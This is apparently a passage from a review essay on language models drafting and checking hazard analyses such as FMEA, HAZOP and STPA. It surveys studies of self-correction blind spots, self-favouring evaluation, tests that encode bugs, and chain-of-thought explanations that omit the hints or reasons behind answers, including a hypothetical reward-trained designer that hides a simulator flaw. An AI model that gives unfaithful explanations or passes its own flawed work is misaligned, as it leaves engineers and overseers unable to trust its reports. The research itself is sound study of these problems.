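The safety analysts called the chapter incomplete but thought it offered a starting point. They estimated that it would cut the time needed to produce the full analysis by about 50%, but nobody timed the work. The case study describes the reduction as "approximately" 50% in some places, "more than" 50% in another and "up to" 50% in a third. The figure is plausible for typing, formatting and collecting facts. Whether it holds for the finished document depends on how long reviewers need to find errors like the leak rate, which the test did not measure.

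The laboratory had planned a stricter evaluation. In an earlier report, also called *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing the tool's document section by section with the approved analysis that people had written for the same building. Experts who had not worked on the original would score the tool's document on a checklist, and Department of Energy staff would then conduct a mock review using their criteria for real submissions. But the team chose a newer template for which no finished example was public, so it had nothing to compare the chapter with. The experts gave comments instead of scores, and the case study reports no mock review. The comparison would have been especially useful because it could have shown what the tool left out.

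The authors also had some reason to want a good result. They work for the laboratory that built the database they connected the tool to, and they plan to use the tool on another reactor test facility. But they report the errors openly, including several that make the tool look bad.

### Hazards that people had already found

The team's uploaded files included a hazard evaluation and an FMEA that engineers had already completed, so the tool had to summarise known hazards, not find new ones. For the battery cooling plate, the equivalent would be to give a model the finished FMEA and ask for an overview. A model could do this perfectly and still be unable to notice that a flake of sealant might clog a channel. The chosen chapter is also mostly descriptive, and the detailed hazard and accident analyses belong in other chapters.

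The tool's built-in review was weak too. The GPT-4o instance that reviewed the text had the same training as the one that wrote it. If that training led the writing instance to associate any reactor with emergency core cooling, the reviewing instance could easily accept such a system as plausible. The software also limited how long the instances could discuss a section and sometimes cut them off midway. The feature for checking the whole document did not work at the time. The errors in the chapter therefore do not show how well a complete automated review would have performed.

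In March 2026 the US Department of Energy announced a second test, on the same paper reactor. Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, converted the reactor's preliminary safety analysis into part of a licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors. It produced 208 pages in one day, compared with the four to six weeks a team of people typically needs, according to the department's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026). The one day covers only the writing, and an expert then checked the pages for accuracy, consistency and missing information. The department praises the result for "quality, rigor, and depth" but gives no count of errors.

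*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives a more cautious description. The expert called the pages "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version for others to correct. Experts had written all three safety analyses that the tool used as its main sources, as well as step-by-step instructions that set out what each section needed and required the tool to cite a source for its claims.

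Gordian sometimes had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range. Coolant might normally leave the cooling plate at 25 to 35 °C and become dangerous only above 60 °C. If a document gave 60 °C as the top of the normal range, an operator could run the pack up to the point of danger without expecting an alarm. Both figures would appear in the source documents, so a reviewer who only checked that they were there would miss the error.

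According to the department, the tool was good at noticing missing information. This is believable because a licence application has fixed requirements, so a required value missing from the sources leaves a visible gap. No regulation, however, lists every hazard of a new design. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the output was incomplete because the preliminary analyses were incomplete, and called this "not a failure of the tool". That is fair for a conversion tool, but an engineer who wants a hazard analysis needs it to identify hazards that nobody has recorded yet.

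### Studies in which models had to propose hazards

Several research groups have given models the harder task of identifying hazards on their own. Most of the detailed results come from models that have since been replaced, so they are best read as a record of what those earlier models got wrong.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model) the same instructions and the same drawing of a plant's pipes, valves and instruments. Each model had to produce a complete HAZOP worksheet, which the researchers compared with one that experts had prepared. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' version, but only 19 to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the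 highest rate of validity, only about 13 of those would have been usable.

The two results are compatible because a scenario can use the right vocabulary and still be wrong. "Valve fails closed, pressure rises, vessel ruptures" reads like something an expert wrote, even if the valve is on the outlet of a different vessel. An engineer who skims the worksheet could think much better of it than one who traces every scenario on the drawing.

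The safeguards the models suggested were also heavily biased towards procedures, such as telling an operator to check a valve. Engineers usually prefer a physical safeguard, such as a relief valve that opens by itself, because it works even when the operator is tired or busy. A worksheet full of procedures can make each hazard look covered even though the plant itself has hardly changed.

The first studies of STPA with ChatGPT found that the result depended on how people used it. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, chose two systems for which human experts had already published analyses. One was a car's automatic emergency brake and the other was a system that adjusts electricity use to prevent shortages. The researchers tried three ways of working:

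- They named the system and the method and let ChatGPT do the whole analysis in one go.
- They led it through the method step by step, without examining its answers.
- They examined each answer, added their own knowledge and then asked the next question.

When ChatGPT did the analysis in one go, it found some unsafe commands that the published analyses lacked but missed others they contained. With step-by-step guidance, it found everything in the published analyses and more. The version with expert input found the most, but it also took the most time and skill, and some of its extra findings may be due to the experts' second look at the system. The studies covered only two systems and one version of ChatGPT.

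In a further experiment in the same paper, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 38 commands in the electricity system, using three different prompts for each. A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe command in STPA raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over a plain question. But it yielded on average 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert and be specific. A reviewer who counted only errors would have preferred the stricter prompt, even though its lists omitted more real hazards.

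Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA without help. They also tested the models on FRAM, a method that examines how variations in everyday work can combine to cause trouble. Both models failed to treat the system as a connected whole and did not follow up on their own earlier answers. Failing to follow up is a basic fault in STPA because each step builds on the one before. Siddique cites one early test in which 64% of a model's responses contained something useful, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

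The most favourable figures are for failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA). Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, gave general-purpose models diagrams of automotive systems and compared their answers with expert-validated ones. The models were 92% accurate at reading signals from the diagrams and categorising the components. Their scores for severity, occurrence and detection were 70 to 90% accurate.

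These percentages can overstate the quality of the analysis. If a model misses a component in the diagram, the FMEA has no rows for it. The risk priority number is the product of three scores, so one wrong score makes it wrong. If errors in the three scores were independent, 90% accuracy on each would leave 73% of rows with all three correct, and 70% accuracy would leave 34%. In practice the errors probably cluster in difficult rows, which would leave more rows fully correct. The models were also unreliable at devising new ways to detect a failure, and poor diagrams made their output noticeably worse.

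More recent HAZOP work mostly aims to produce a draft for experts to correct. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a series of prompts that produces about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (2025), Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues used several prompting techniques on a portable water plant and had experts on the system review the coverage and accuracy of the results. Language models can clearly draft worksheets quickly, but a reviewer who spent five minutes on each of Liang and Sin's 200 rows would need almost 17 hours, and might by then be framing the hazards mainly as the draft does.

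### How models from 2026 rate risks

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of newer models. The test uses 3,000 cases from real car projects, in which certified safety engineers had analysed what would happen if a vehicle produced drive force that nobody had asked for. Each case specifies the driving situation, including the speed, the weather, the type of road and who is nearby. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had to describe the hazardous event and then rate its risk, with three similar solved cases as examples.

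The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, derives the risk class from three ratings. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the driving situation occurs, and controllability is how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm. A fixed table turns the ratings into a class from A to D, with D the most serious, or into "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary quality procedures are enough. The cases in this test go up to C.

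GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1, at 0.261 out of 1. Macro-F1 is an average over the risk classes, so a rare, serious class counts as much as a common, mild one. GPT-5.5 chose the right class in 41.5% of cases. One of the Qwen models reached 53.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first, but its macro-F1 was slightly lower. QM is over-represented in the data, so a model that chooses it often can be right more often while missing serious risks.

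The errors that matter most are those that rate a hazard too low. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the cases that engineers had placed in classes A to C were rated QM. This share rose to 41.0% when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, and even for class C it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. In a real project, a hazard rated QM would lose the special safety requirements that its proper class brings, much as a milder rating for MCAS made it easier for Boeing to rely on a single sensor. Wu and colleagues do not establish why written reasoning had this effect. Perhaps a model can usually think of some way the driver might avoid the crash, and then gives this too much weight.

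The results for controllability fit this guess. The models generally did worst on this rating, and the best score was only 0.216. Boeing's assessment also went wrong on this kind of question when it assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Answering it requires knowing how quickly people notice and correct a fault, which design drawings and traffic descriptions don't show.

The models almost always identified the people at risk, with scores close to 1, but their accounts of how the fault leads to harm scored at most 0.2 because they often left out details that made the situation dangerous. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored each answer by comparing it with the engineers' version. On a sample of 180 answers, its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers. A low score could sometimes mean that the model described a different but equally real chain of events. Even so,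 it is hard to agree with Wu and colleagues that the models "generally perform well on hazardous-event generation".

Human engineers also disagree on some of these ratings. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The two had trained together on the definitions and were reviewing an existing analysis, which probably brought their answers closer than if each had written one from scratch. But the models' errors are far too frequent for expert disagreement to explain.

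This test does not measure whether models can find hazards, because every case includes the failure mode and the resulting vehicle-level hazard. A model that scored 1 would be good at explaining and rating a fault that somebody had pointed out, but it might still leave that fault out of a hazard analysis it wrote itself.

### Why nobody can measure completeness

To measure the completeness of a hazard analysis, a researcher would divide the number of real hazards it lists by the total number in the design. That total is unknown, since engineers would not need the analysis if they already had a full list of the hazards.

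Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as a hazard list written by engineers. Suppose engineers write their own FMEA for the cooling plate, with 50 hazards, and 36 of the model's 40 hazards are on it. The model has found 72% of the engineers' list. Its other four entries may be mistakes or real hazards that the engineers overlooked. In the emergency-brake study, ChatGPT found valid unsafe commands that the published expert analysis had missed. If neither list includes the clogged channel, the score stays at 72% however dangerous that channel is.

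In other studies, such as the HAZOP study, experts mark each entry as valid or invalid. Qi and colleagues instead count the correct entries and call the total "comprehensiveness", but a list of 30 correct hazards could be nearly complete for one system and omit most of the hazards of another. Both methods can detect false entries, but neither directly measures omissions.

Even the substitutes are scarce. Liang and Sin compared different sets of prompts because they had no industrial worksheets to use as a standard. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) notes that no structured collection of STPA results exists, although missing a single unsafe command can leave a critical risk uncovered. Some developers turn to their own method for a standard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), for example, describes an STPA tool applied to itself. Companies' incident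 records could reveal hazards missing from old analyses, but Siddique points out that companies rarely share them because they fear lawsuits and the loss of trade secrets.

More data would help, though Siddique argues that it would not produce a single correct answer. Five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes) for the same system, because they divide it up differently and have seen different things go wrong. The right rating for a hazard also depends on where people use the product. An unexpected arm movement by a robot is a small problem in a supervised factory work area and a critical one in the home of somebody with dementia. These differences are a good reason to distrust any single score for a hazard analysis, but a weaker reason to give up on measuring omissions, since engineers who draw different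 diagrams can still agree that a blocked channel will overheat a cell.

The overlap between two hazard lists can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count the marked ones in a second catch. For hazard lists of 50 and 40 entries that share 36, the estimated total is 50 × 40 ÷ 36, or about 56. The two lists together contain 54 hazards, so about two would still be missing. But the method assumes that every entry is real and that the two searches are independent. If the engineers and the model both relied on simulations with clean coolant, both lists would omit the clogged channel, and the estimate would be too low.

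A researcher could also give a model the design documents of a product that later failed and see whether its analysis predicts the failure. For a famous case like the 737 MAX, this would prove little, because the model's training data probably included the accident reports. An unpublished incident would be a fairer test. An engineer could also plant a fault in a sound design and check whether the analysis mentions it. This can show that a model misses faults of a known kind, but a good result would be weaker evidence that it finds faults no engineer thought to plant.

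### Designs that people made

People designed the reactor in the Idaho case study, the plant in the HAZOP study, and the cars, brakes and electricity system in the others. These studies therefore measure only the capability gap. None of the models was analyzing its own design, and nobody had trained them on whether reviewers approved designs they had produced.

A model that generated the design might do better than these results suggest, because it may have information from the shapes it rejected, while the models in these studies had only the drawings and text people gave them. It might also do worse, because an assumption that shaped the design could carry over into the search for hazards. A researcher could test this by planting the same kind of fault in a plate designed by a model and in one designed by an engineer, then asking that model to analyse both. If it reported the fault less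 often in its own plate, ignorance of that kind of fault could not alone explain the difference.

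## Models that check their own work

Comparing how a model treats its own mistakes and other people's is easier in arithmetic than in cooling-plate design. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical mistakes in users' messages and in models' own replies. The 14 language models in the main test, which answered without reasoning first, often corrected the user's mistake but left the same one in their own reply. Models that reason first showed little or no such difference, though other experiments suggest that they still miss many errors they made themselves.

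### The same error in two places

A chat model's input is divided into turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. With open models, a researcher can write the beginning of the model's turn and let the model continue. For instance, Tsui asked what 1 + 1 is and put "The answer is 3" either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. A model that corrects this error in the user's message evidently has the information needed to correct it in its own reply.

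The test had 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school maths problems with a mistake in the worked solution, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes made by language models. The table shows how often models without reasoning still reached the right answer.

| Problems | Mistake in the user's message | Mistake in the model's reply | Mistake in the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
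| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the relative drop from the first column of results to the second the "self-correction blind spot". It is 79% for school maths and averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. The last column gives the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the mistake and let the model continue, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could correct themselves, and mostly needed a cue to do it.

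The two versions differ in where the mistake appears in the conversation as well as in whose mistake it is. A model that receives a message has to respond, whereas a model that has just written "The answer is 3" can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the experimental design cannot separate these effects. If the position in the conversation matters most, an engineer can easily remedy the problem by pasting the finished FMEA into a new message and asking the model to check it.

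That remedy may not achieve much, however, because most of the mistakes in the experiment were not the tested model's own. In a smaller test, Tsui took errors that three small models had made and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of the errors. They had enough knowledge to correct those but had left them in their own answers. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, in which case it makes no difference whose turn the error is in. The 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how many of its own errors a model overlooks in practice.

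### Training on polished answers

Tsui thinks models have this blind spot because the examples that teach them to answer questions rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. People who write such examples leave out their false starts, and people who rate answers prefer clean ones. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several widely used training sets. The typical example contained none in the ordinary sets, but 30 in one large set written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

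Tsui tested this explanation by training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets. The model's blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples were unrelated to maths, yet the model became better at correcting maths errors. It had probably learned a habit of going back over its text, since it could hardly have learned much maths from these examples.

Hazard analyses are probably polished in the same way. A published FMEA does not show the analyst going back after row 150 to add a forgotten failure. A model that learned from such documents would have seen complete tables, but rarely how someone notices that a table is incomplete.

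### Models that reason first

Tsui could not test most commercial models, because their providers do not let users write the beginning of the model's reply. The two exceptions, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%, but newer models have since replaced both. Open models that reason before answering had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning they corrected errors in their own text slightly more often than in the user's. Engineers would now mostly use reasoning models for a design task, and the 64.5% figure probably has little relevance to those models.

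*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, a model's own intermediate step was labeled as somebody else's. This generally helped ordinary models point out an error in the step, but it did not help gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model that already pointed out 76.7% of the errors without the label.

*RiddleBench* (2025) used logic puzzles to test whether QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, could recognise flawed reasoning. It recognised the flaw in 44.1% of cases when another model had written the reasoning, but in only 17.3% when it had written the reasoning itself. The same model had looked good at correcting itself in Tsui's experiment, where it most often continued with "Wait" after a planted mistake in a school maths problem.

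The paper attributes the difference to QwQ's bias towards confirming its own work. A simpler explanation is that QwQ's own errors were harder for it to detect than the planted ones. A model has already failed to catch its own errors once, while writing them, whereas a planted mistake is often one it would never have made. The approver of a cooling plate has the same problem under either explanation, because the errors in a self-written analysis are the designer model's own.

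### Asking for a second look

Asking a model to check its answer can also make the answer worse. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested models on materials-science problems. Five non-reasoning models reviewed their own answers and could revise them. The revisions improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. The damage was greatest on easy questions, where the first answer was usually right. When a revision did help, the model had usually found a wrong formula, a calculation error or a misunderstood concept. The paper concludes that checking a solution in this field often takes nearly as much knowledge as finding it.

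A model asked to recheck its own FMEA might delete a correct row or lower a correct severity score. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions instead of assuming that the later one is better.

The session in which a model reviews its work may also matter. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had a model review them in several ways. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced the document, scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse, and a second review there scored 21.7%. A fresh session therefore seems better than reviewing twice in the original one, but the evidence that it is better than reviewing there once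 is weak. All these scores are low for documents on which someone's safety might depend.

### Generous marks for one's own work

A reviewer may have to judge whether work is good enough as well as look for particular errors in it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) measured how ten frontier models rated qualities such as the correctness of code and the safety of actions on a computer. The models often rated the same work better when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was strongest for work the model had just produced, and much weaker or absent for work by people or other models that was falsely presented as the model's own. Tests that use prepared examples instead of work the model has just produced can therefore underestimate the bias. This is a good reason not to have a designer model judge the safety of its plate in the same conversation in which it designed the plate.

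In a related tendency that researchers call self-preference, a model comparing several texts favours the one it wrote. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models that are better at recognising their own text also favour it more strongly. A strong model may favour its own text partly because that text is the best of those it compares.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examined another ordinary explanation for self-preference. A model that answers a question wrongly and then chooses its own answer over a better one may be favouring itself, but it may also be unable to tell which is better, since it could not answer the question in the first place. The researchers replaced the model's answer with an equally inferior one from another model and asked the original model to choose again. If favouritism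 were the cause, it should have chosen the inferior answer much less often, but mostly it did not. This inability to judge accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant after accounting for it.

Some favouritism remained, and in one set of everyday requests it grew with model size. On that test, the three smallest Qwen models showed none. The model with 7 billion parameters was 4.9 percentage points more likely to choose an inferior answer when the answer was its own, and the one with 32 billion was 11.9 points more likely. These are older models, and the trend may not hold for newer ones.

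For a hazard analysis, a model's inability to judge is probably the bigger danger. A model that does not understand how a blocked channel affects one cell would approve an FMEA that omits the problem, whoever wrote it. Another model with the same gap in knowledge might approve it too.

### Programs and their tests

Software testing is a closer parallel to a self-written hazard analysis. Programmers write unit tests, short programs that run one part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. Many now have one model write both the program and its tests, so the model has to work out what could go wrong with something it has just made. A researcher can measure how well it does this by running the tests.

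*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) examines models that test their own code. When a model wrote its tests after writing faulty code, fault detection fell to 14%, significantly below the rate for tests generated independently of the code. In some cases, the program and the tests contained the same error, so every test passed. A programmer might take this as evidence that the program works.

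*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) shows how this happens, though with bugs that people had made in real Java projects. One function was supposed to check whether two pieces of text were the same, even if the software stored them in different formats. Because of a bug, it returned "no" whenever the formats differed. A model that read this code wrote a test that required the result to be "no". The test matched what the program did instead of what it should do, so it would have failed only after somebody fixed the bug.

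The researchers had 11 models write tests from the buggy and the corrected versions of 318 functions, then ran the tests on both versions. Of the tests written from buggy code, 3.84% required the wrong behaviour and 2.98% exposed the bug. For tests written from corrected code, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. Most of the other tests covered behaviour that the bug did not affect, or failed on both versions.

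Reasoning models were misled more often, writing tests that required the wrong behaviour in 4.61% of cases, compared with 2.94% for other models. But they also wrote the most useful tests when the code was correct. Perhaps they follow the code more closely, which helps only when the code is correct.

The best remedy in the study was to have a model read the code and describe what the function was meant to do, then write tests from that description with the code hidden. This raised the average number of buggy functions detected from 45 to 73 out of 318. When the model could see both the code and the description, it detected only 52. Models given just the function's name, its inputs and the surrounding program detected 55, which was still more than when they could read the buggy code.

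A designer model could follow the same order with the cooling plate. It would start from the requirements, such as that no cell may overheat during ten years of driving, and list ways they could be violated before looking at the drawings. But the improved method still missed more than three-quarters of the buggy functions. It might also work less well on a model's own mistakes, because a model that misunderstood the task when writing the program could repeat the misunderstanding in the description.

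### A hazard analysis tool that analysed itself

The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* comes closest to a self-written hazard analysis. Its developers at Iowa State University wrote 29 principles for it. Twenty-one cover the content of an analysis (for example, the tool must not invent safety standards), and eight cover how the tool runs (it must log every request to a language model, for instance). The developers then had the tool carry out an STPA on a description of itself, and a program searched the result for keywords for each principle.

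With two strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the analysis matched 18 of the 21 principles about content and all eight about operation. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it matched 12 of the content principles and three of the operation principles. The developers conclude that the analysis is limited by the models' ability rather than the wording of the principles.

The difference between the pairs is large, but the high scores could partly reflect copying, because the models had the principles in their instructions while they wrote the analysis. When the developers ran the weaker pair without any principles, it matched six of the eight principles about operation, twice as many as with the full list. An earlier run had suggested the opposite, with a jump to all eight once the models received the full list. The developers report that this result disappeared when they repeated the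 test with fixed settings for randomness. The weaker pair also went from three matches to eight when they expanded the description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, and a longer text gives the program more chances to find a keyword.

Two further checks are more favourable. The tool's analyses of an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system matched none of the eight principles under the full list, so the keywords do not appear in every long analysis. For a second AI tool, which reviews code, the strong pair matched all eight, although the tool's description did not mention logs or fixed model versions. But the instructions again included the principles.

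Even a perfect score would not show that the tool can find unknown hazards. The developers wrote the list of 29 principles and chose the keywords, so finding or missing a danger outside the list does not change the score. The eight principles about operation also came from an STPA of the same kind of tool, and a second analysis based on the same questions is likely to produce similar answers. The weaker pair matched six without help, which suggests that many of these dangers are common knowledge. No safety engineers scored the analyses independently, though they might have found hazards that both the developers and the models had missed.

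The developers' other experiment, which gives more practical guidance, used 20 requests they had written to provoke known faults, such as invented references and excessive confidence. They scored the answers from 0 to 2. The model's average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 when its instructions included the 21 principles about content, but only to 1.05 when it was given general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. Specific instructions can evidently prevent faults that somebody has already thought of. The instruction "Check every narrow channel for blockage" would probably work on the cooling plate, but only an engineer who already suspected the problem would write it.

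### Flaws that a model recognises but does not describe

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a model could detect a bad answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it. They trained models to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in a video game.

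They then had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. One used the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each summary had a flaw. The other used its written criticisms, with people deciding whether these were valid and how serious they were. The yes-or-no judgement picked better summaries, so the model seemed to recognise some flaws that it did not put into words. This gap did not shrink in larger models. It also appeared in a logic puzzle, but the written criticisms did better on addition problems and a reading test.

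The result for summaries has another possible explanation. The models had learned from summaries by many people, and a model might have recognised the style of a careless writer without noticing any particular flaw. The people who judged the summaries also missed flaws. They found about 50% more flaws when they were shown the model's criticisms, so the criticisms were useful even though they were incomplete.

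*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that write out their reasoning. The researchers planted errors in the reasoning for school maths problems. In 55 to 78% of cases, DeepSeek's R1 models reached the correct answer although the error remained in the text. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6% of cases. The small Qwen3-4B did so more often, openly recovering from 42.7% of the errors in the same problems and 81.9% in a harder set.

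A designer model might widen a coolant channel in a battery's cooling plate because a narrower one had overheated a cell in simulation, and never mention overheating in the FMEA. The plate would be safer, but an engineer who later narrowed the channel to save weight would not know that this could overheat a cell. Whether a model's account of its design includes the real reasons is a separate problem.

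### The clogged channel again

Most of these experiments concern written errors, such as a wrong sum or a faulty line of code. The FMEA omits the clogged channel, so there is no false statement about the channel to make the model reconsider. Adding "Wait" after row 200 might lead the model to write another row, but the maths results don't show whether that row would be about a flake of sealant or another worn seal.

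An engineer could test the model's knowledge by asking what would happen if debris blocked one channel. If the answer is correct, the row is missing because nothing led the model to use that knowledge, and a fresh session or a list made from the requirements might prompt it to add the row. If the answer is wrong, another round of self-review will probably not help.

Reasoning models did well on Tsui's planted mistakes and badly on the buggy Java code, probably because a model can discover a wrong sum by redoing it, but code that consistently does the wrong thing contradicts only the programmer's intention, which may not be written down anywhere. The assumption of clean coolant is like the faulty code because the channel widths, pump pressure and simulated temperatures all agree with it. A model that rechecks them carefully will find them correct. To discover the problem, it would probably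 need information from outside the design, such as a requirement limiting how dirty the coolant may become, or inspection records from older plates.

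## Explanations that do not match how the answer was produced

An engineer who asks the designer model why one channel of the cooling plate narrows to under a millimetre will probably get a sensible answer. Suppose the model writes that the narrowing leaves more metal around a nearby mounting bolt, which helps the plate withstand the coolant pressure. The engineer calculates the stresses and confirms this. But the model may have narrowed the channel because the cell above ran coolest in the load data, so more coolant could go to hotter cells.

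A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the output. The bolt explanation is correct about the plate but unfaithful. To check faithfulness, engineers have to change something and see whether the model's output changes too. Researchers have mostly done this with quiz questions, which are much simpler than a cooling plate.

### Planting a hint

In the usual test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. The researcher then asks again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor. If the model justifies B purely from the subject matter, its reasoning is unfaithful.

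The model's reasoning is text it writes before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text may not accurately record how the model reached the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought still treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, by adding six kinds of hint to questions from two standard collections, one covering many academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that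 mentioned it, so a detailed justification may still omit the real reason. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) made models rely on hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Something similar could happen if a developer trained the designer model to produce designs with low simulated temperatures. The simulation might be too coarse to show overheating near very narrow channels, and the model could learn to draw them because they score well. Its explanation would probably still be about heat transfer, since explanations of cooling plates usually are.

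### Twelve newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to the wrong option suggested by a hint in the text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint and relied on it in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones, but faithfulness varied greatly with the kind of hint.

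| What the hint claimed | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

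The lowest figure is the most worrying for a self-written analysis, because a designer model works from its own earlier drafts. If the first draft had a narrow channel, the model might keep it through ten revisions because it was already there, and then give an engineering reason for it.

Helpful influences may be even harder to see. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A designer model might likewise not mention a fact in the load data that improved the plate, even though the plate's safety depends on that fact.

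Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords related to the hints. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short, and nobody had asked the models what influenced them. Either way, an FMEA is a final answer, so a reviewer may learn more by also seeing the reasoning behind it. But many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which could leave out the same information.

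### What counts as a mention

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. Young's second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and let three other models judge the rest. It produced an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by this method, at 98.9%, but seventh in Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, at 68.3%. For the hint about the professor, the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%.

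Much of this difference probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor but then argues for the same option on other grounds. Such reasoning may or may not be faithful, depending on whether those grounds would have been enough without the professor, and a judge can't tell that from the text alone. Young's 74.8% rate for DeepSeek-R1 is therefore not evidence that the model has improved since Anthropic measured 39%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

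Zaman and Srivastava object to the test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false, because any short account of a large computation must leave things out. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When models could use more computation per question, they mentioned hints much more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

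This is a fair defence of the models, but it helps a reviewer less. If the designer model narrowed the channel both for the bolt and because the cell was cool, an explanation that mentions only the bolt is incomplete rather than false, but the reviewer still doesn't learn that the plate depends on the cool cell. One easy remedy, given this objection, is to ask the model for every factor that affected the width and let it answer at length.

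### Adding 36 and 59

Hint tests compare a model's inputs with its outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead traced part of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built an approximate copy of the model from parts that respond to recognisable things, such as a number ending in 9, and traced which parts influenced which. They checked their findings by suppressing the corresponding activity in the original model and observing how its output changed.

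When the model added 36 and 59, two paths ran in parallel:

- **The rough path** treated the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and produced a sum near 92. (The estimate really is rough, since 36 + 60 is 96.)
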